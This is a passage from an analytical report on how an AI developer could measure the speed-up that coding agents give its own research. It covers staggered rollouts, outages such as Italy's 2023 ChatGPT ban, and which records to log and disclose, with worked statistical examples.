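Spillover between teams can bias the result in either direction. Suppose a new agent raises output by 20 percent in the teams that have it. If those teams improve shared code and this raises the waiting teams' output by 5 percent, the measured difference is 15 percentage points. But teams with the agent may run more experiments and leave fewer chips for the waiting teams. If the waiting teams' output falls by 5 percent as a result, the measured difference is 25 points, even though their losses offset part of the company's gain.

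Fixing each team's computing budget during the trial would prevent the second problem. To reduce the first, the developer could group teams that share code and give each group access all at once, but this leaves fewer units to compare. If 10 of 20 teams get access early, and changes in output have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across teams, the estimated effect has a standard error of 30 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 13 points. The effect would have to be about 27 points to reach twice its standard error. With 10 groups that vary as much as the teams did, it would have to be 38 points.

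All the teams also contribute to the same model, so the trial can't directly show how much faster that model improved. The analyst would have to convert the teams' gains into model progress with a formula like the earlier one for labour and compute.

Giving randomly chosen individuals early access provides many more units. Staff already use new models before the public does, so the developer would only need to stagger that internal access. Each trial would measure the gain from one model to the next, and the analyst could multiply the gains together. If four models in a row each made researchers 10 percent more productive than the one before, productivity would rise by a factor of 1.1^4 ≈ 1.46.

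If such a trial lasted only a month, its estimate could be far too high or far too low. In Demirer and colleagues' data, commits by users of supervised agents were 259 percent above normal in the first full week after adoption, when people were probably experimenting. In the company study, the gain started small and took nine months to reach 100 percent. A longer trial would be better, but a developer in a race would be reluctant to keep its best model from half its researchers for long.

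Researchers who know that their turn is coming may also hold back suitable tasks until then, as programmers did in METR's second trial. Listing the tasks before the draw helps only if people list the ones they would have done. Even then, one trial may not be conclusive. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of two such tools, notes that results from earlier field experiments ranged from no significant change in merged pull requests to a significant rise.

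If the developer is unwilling to withhold a model from some teams, it could give everyone access and randomly choose which teams receive training first. Suppose agents do 70 percent of the coding in the trained teams and 40 percent in the others, and the trained teams produce 6 percent more. Dividing 6 percent by the 0.3 difference in use gives an effect of 20 percent for going from no use to full use. This assumes that the training affects output only by increasing agent use, and that equal increases in use raise output by equal amounts.

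### Outages and bans as events in reverse

Taking a tool away should undo part of its effect, and outages are useful to study because staff neither choose nor expect them. The closest precedent is Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT at the start of April 2023. Researchers who studied how the ban affected programmers' activity on GitHub reached quite different conclusions.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that programmers who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50 percent less likely to publish a release in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Their total activity didn't change, and output soon recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports that the ban had no systematic effect on experienced programmers' overall output, while less experienced programmers became about 10 percent more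 likely to produce something in the first two business days. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that Italian developers' productivity fell by 6.4 percent during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards.

The studies used the same event and date but different outcomes, groups of programmers and time periods. An AI developer that looked at several measures after an outage could likewise find a large loss, a small loss or a gain, depending on the measure, so it should choose the measure before the next outage.

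The outcome also has to respond within hours or days, which rules out model scores. Staff can postpone work until the agents come back, so the analyst has to include the recovery period to avoid mistaking a delay for a loss. Suppose researchers normally start 100 experiments a day, but start only 60 on each of two days without agents. That is 80 fewer than normal, or 40 percent. If they then start 110 a day for five days, they recover 50 of them, and the net loss is 30, or 15 percent of two normal days' work.

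Outages that take down agents may also take down the computers that run experiments, so the best comparison is with colleagues who depend on a different agent but share the same machines. Even then, the result would measure only how much staff rely on agents now. A company that had never adopted agents might do better than one that suddenly loses them, because it would have kept people, habits and code suited to working without them.

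### What to log and disclose

Most of these designs need records that begin before the next tool arrives. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of AI research automation that companies could track. Several would help, but none is a date of adoption.

| What the developer would record | Use in an event study | Closest metric from Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When each person gets access, and how much they use each model | Event date and dose | Staff surveys and automated time tracking |
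| Gain in efficiency from each research improvement | Outcome | Reduction in the compute needed for a given test score |
| When someone proposes, tests and adopts each improvement | Lead time | None |
| Research staff and compute, by team | Simultaneous shocks | Headcount and distribution of compute |
| When staff hear about a new tool, and which tasks they postpone | Anticipation | None |

The efficiency metric tracks model progress more closely than a count of merged code does. If a developer needs half as much computing power as last year to reach the same score, its efficiency has doubled. But Chan and colleagues define the metric year by year, and two or three annual figures can't show when a break in the trend occurred. Monthly figures, or a figure for each improvement, would be much more useful.

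Their metric for the distribution of compute could also serve as a dose. As agents take over more work, the share of research compute used to run them should rise. They also suggest tracking compute as a share of all research spending, but that is a weaker measure because it rises when chips become more expensive, even if agents do no more work.

Records of when each improvement entered a training run may be the most valuable addition. They would replace the guessed delay of 4 to 12 months with a measured spread of delays. Developers could probably reconstruct some of these records from past code and experiment logs, but they are less likely to recover what staff postponed while waiting for Claude Code or Codex.

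Competitors could learn a lot from such data, so full publication is unlikely. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting and possibly publish only industry totals. They list the distribution of compute and compute's share of research spending among the promising candidates for such reporting. Their recommendations have no legal force.

Industry totals would protect secrets but could hide sudden changes at individual companies. If three equally large developers doubled their rates of progress, one in January, one in May and one in September, the average would rise in three smaller steps, which would look like gradual growth in noisy data. Separate figures for each company would be better, even if they didn't reveal absolute amounts. A developer could set its research compute, agent use and efficiency to 100 in a starting month and publish only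 the changes since then, which are enough to calculate a slope ratio.

A developer could also let an outside evaluator analyze the full data. The two would agree on the event date, outcome and expected delay before the evaluator saw the later scores, to prevent a search for the most convenient result. The redactions in METR's 2026 assessment show why they would also need to agree in advance on which results the evaluator could publish.
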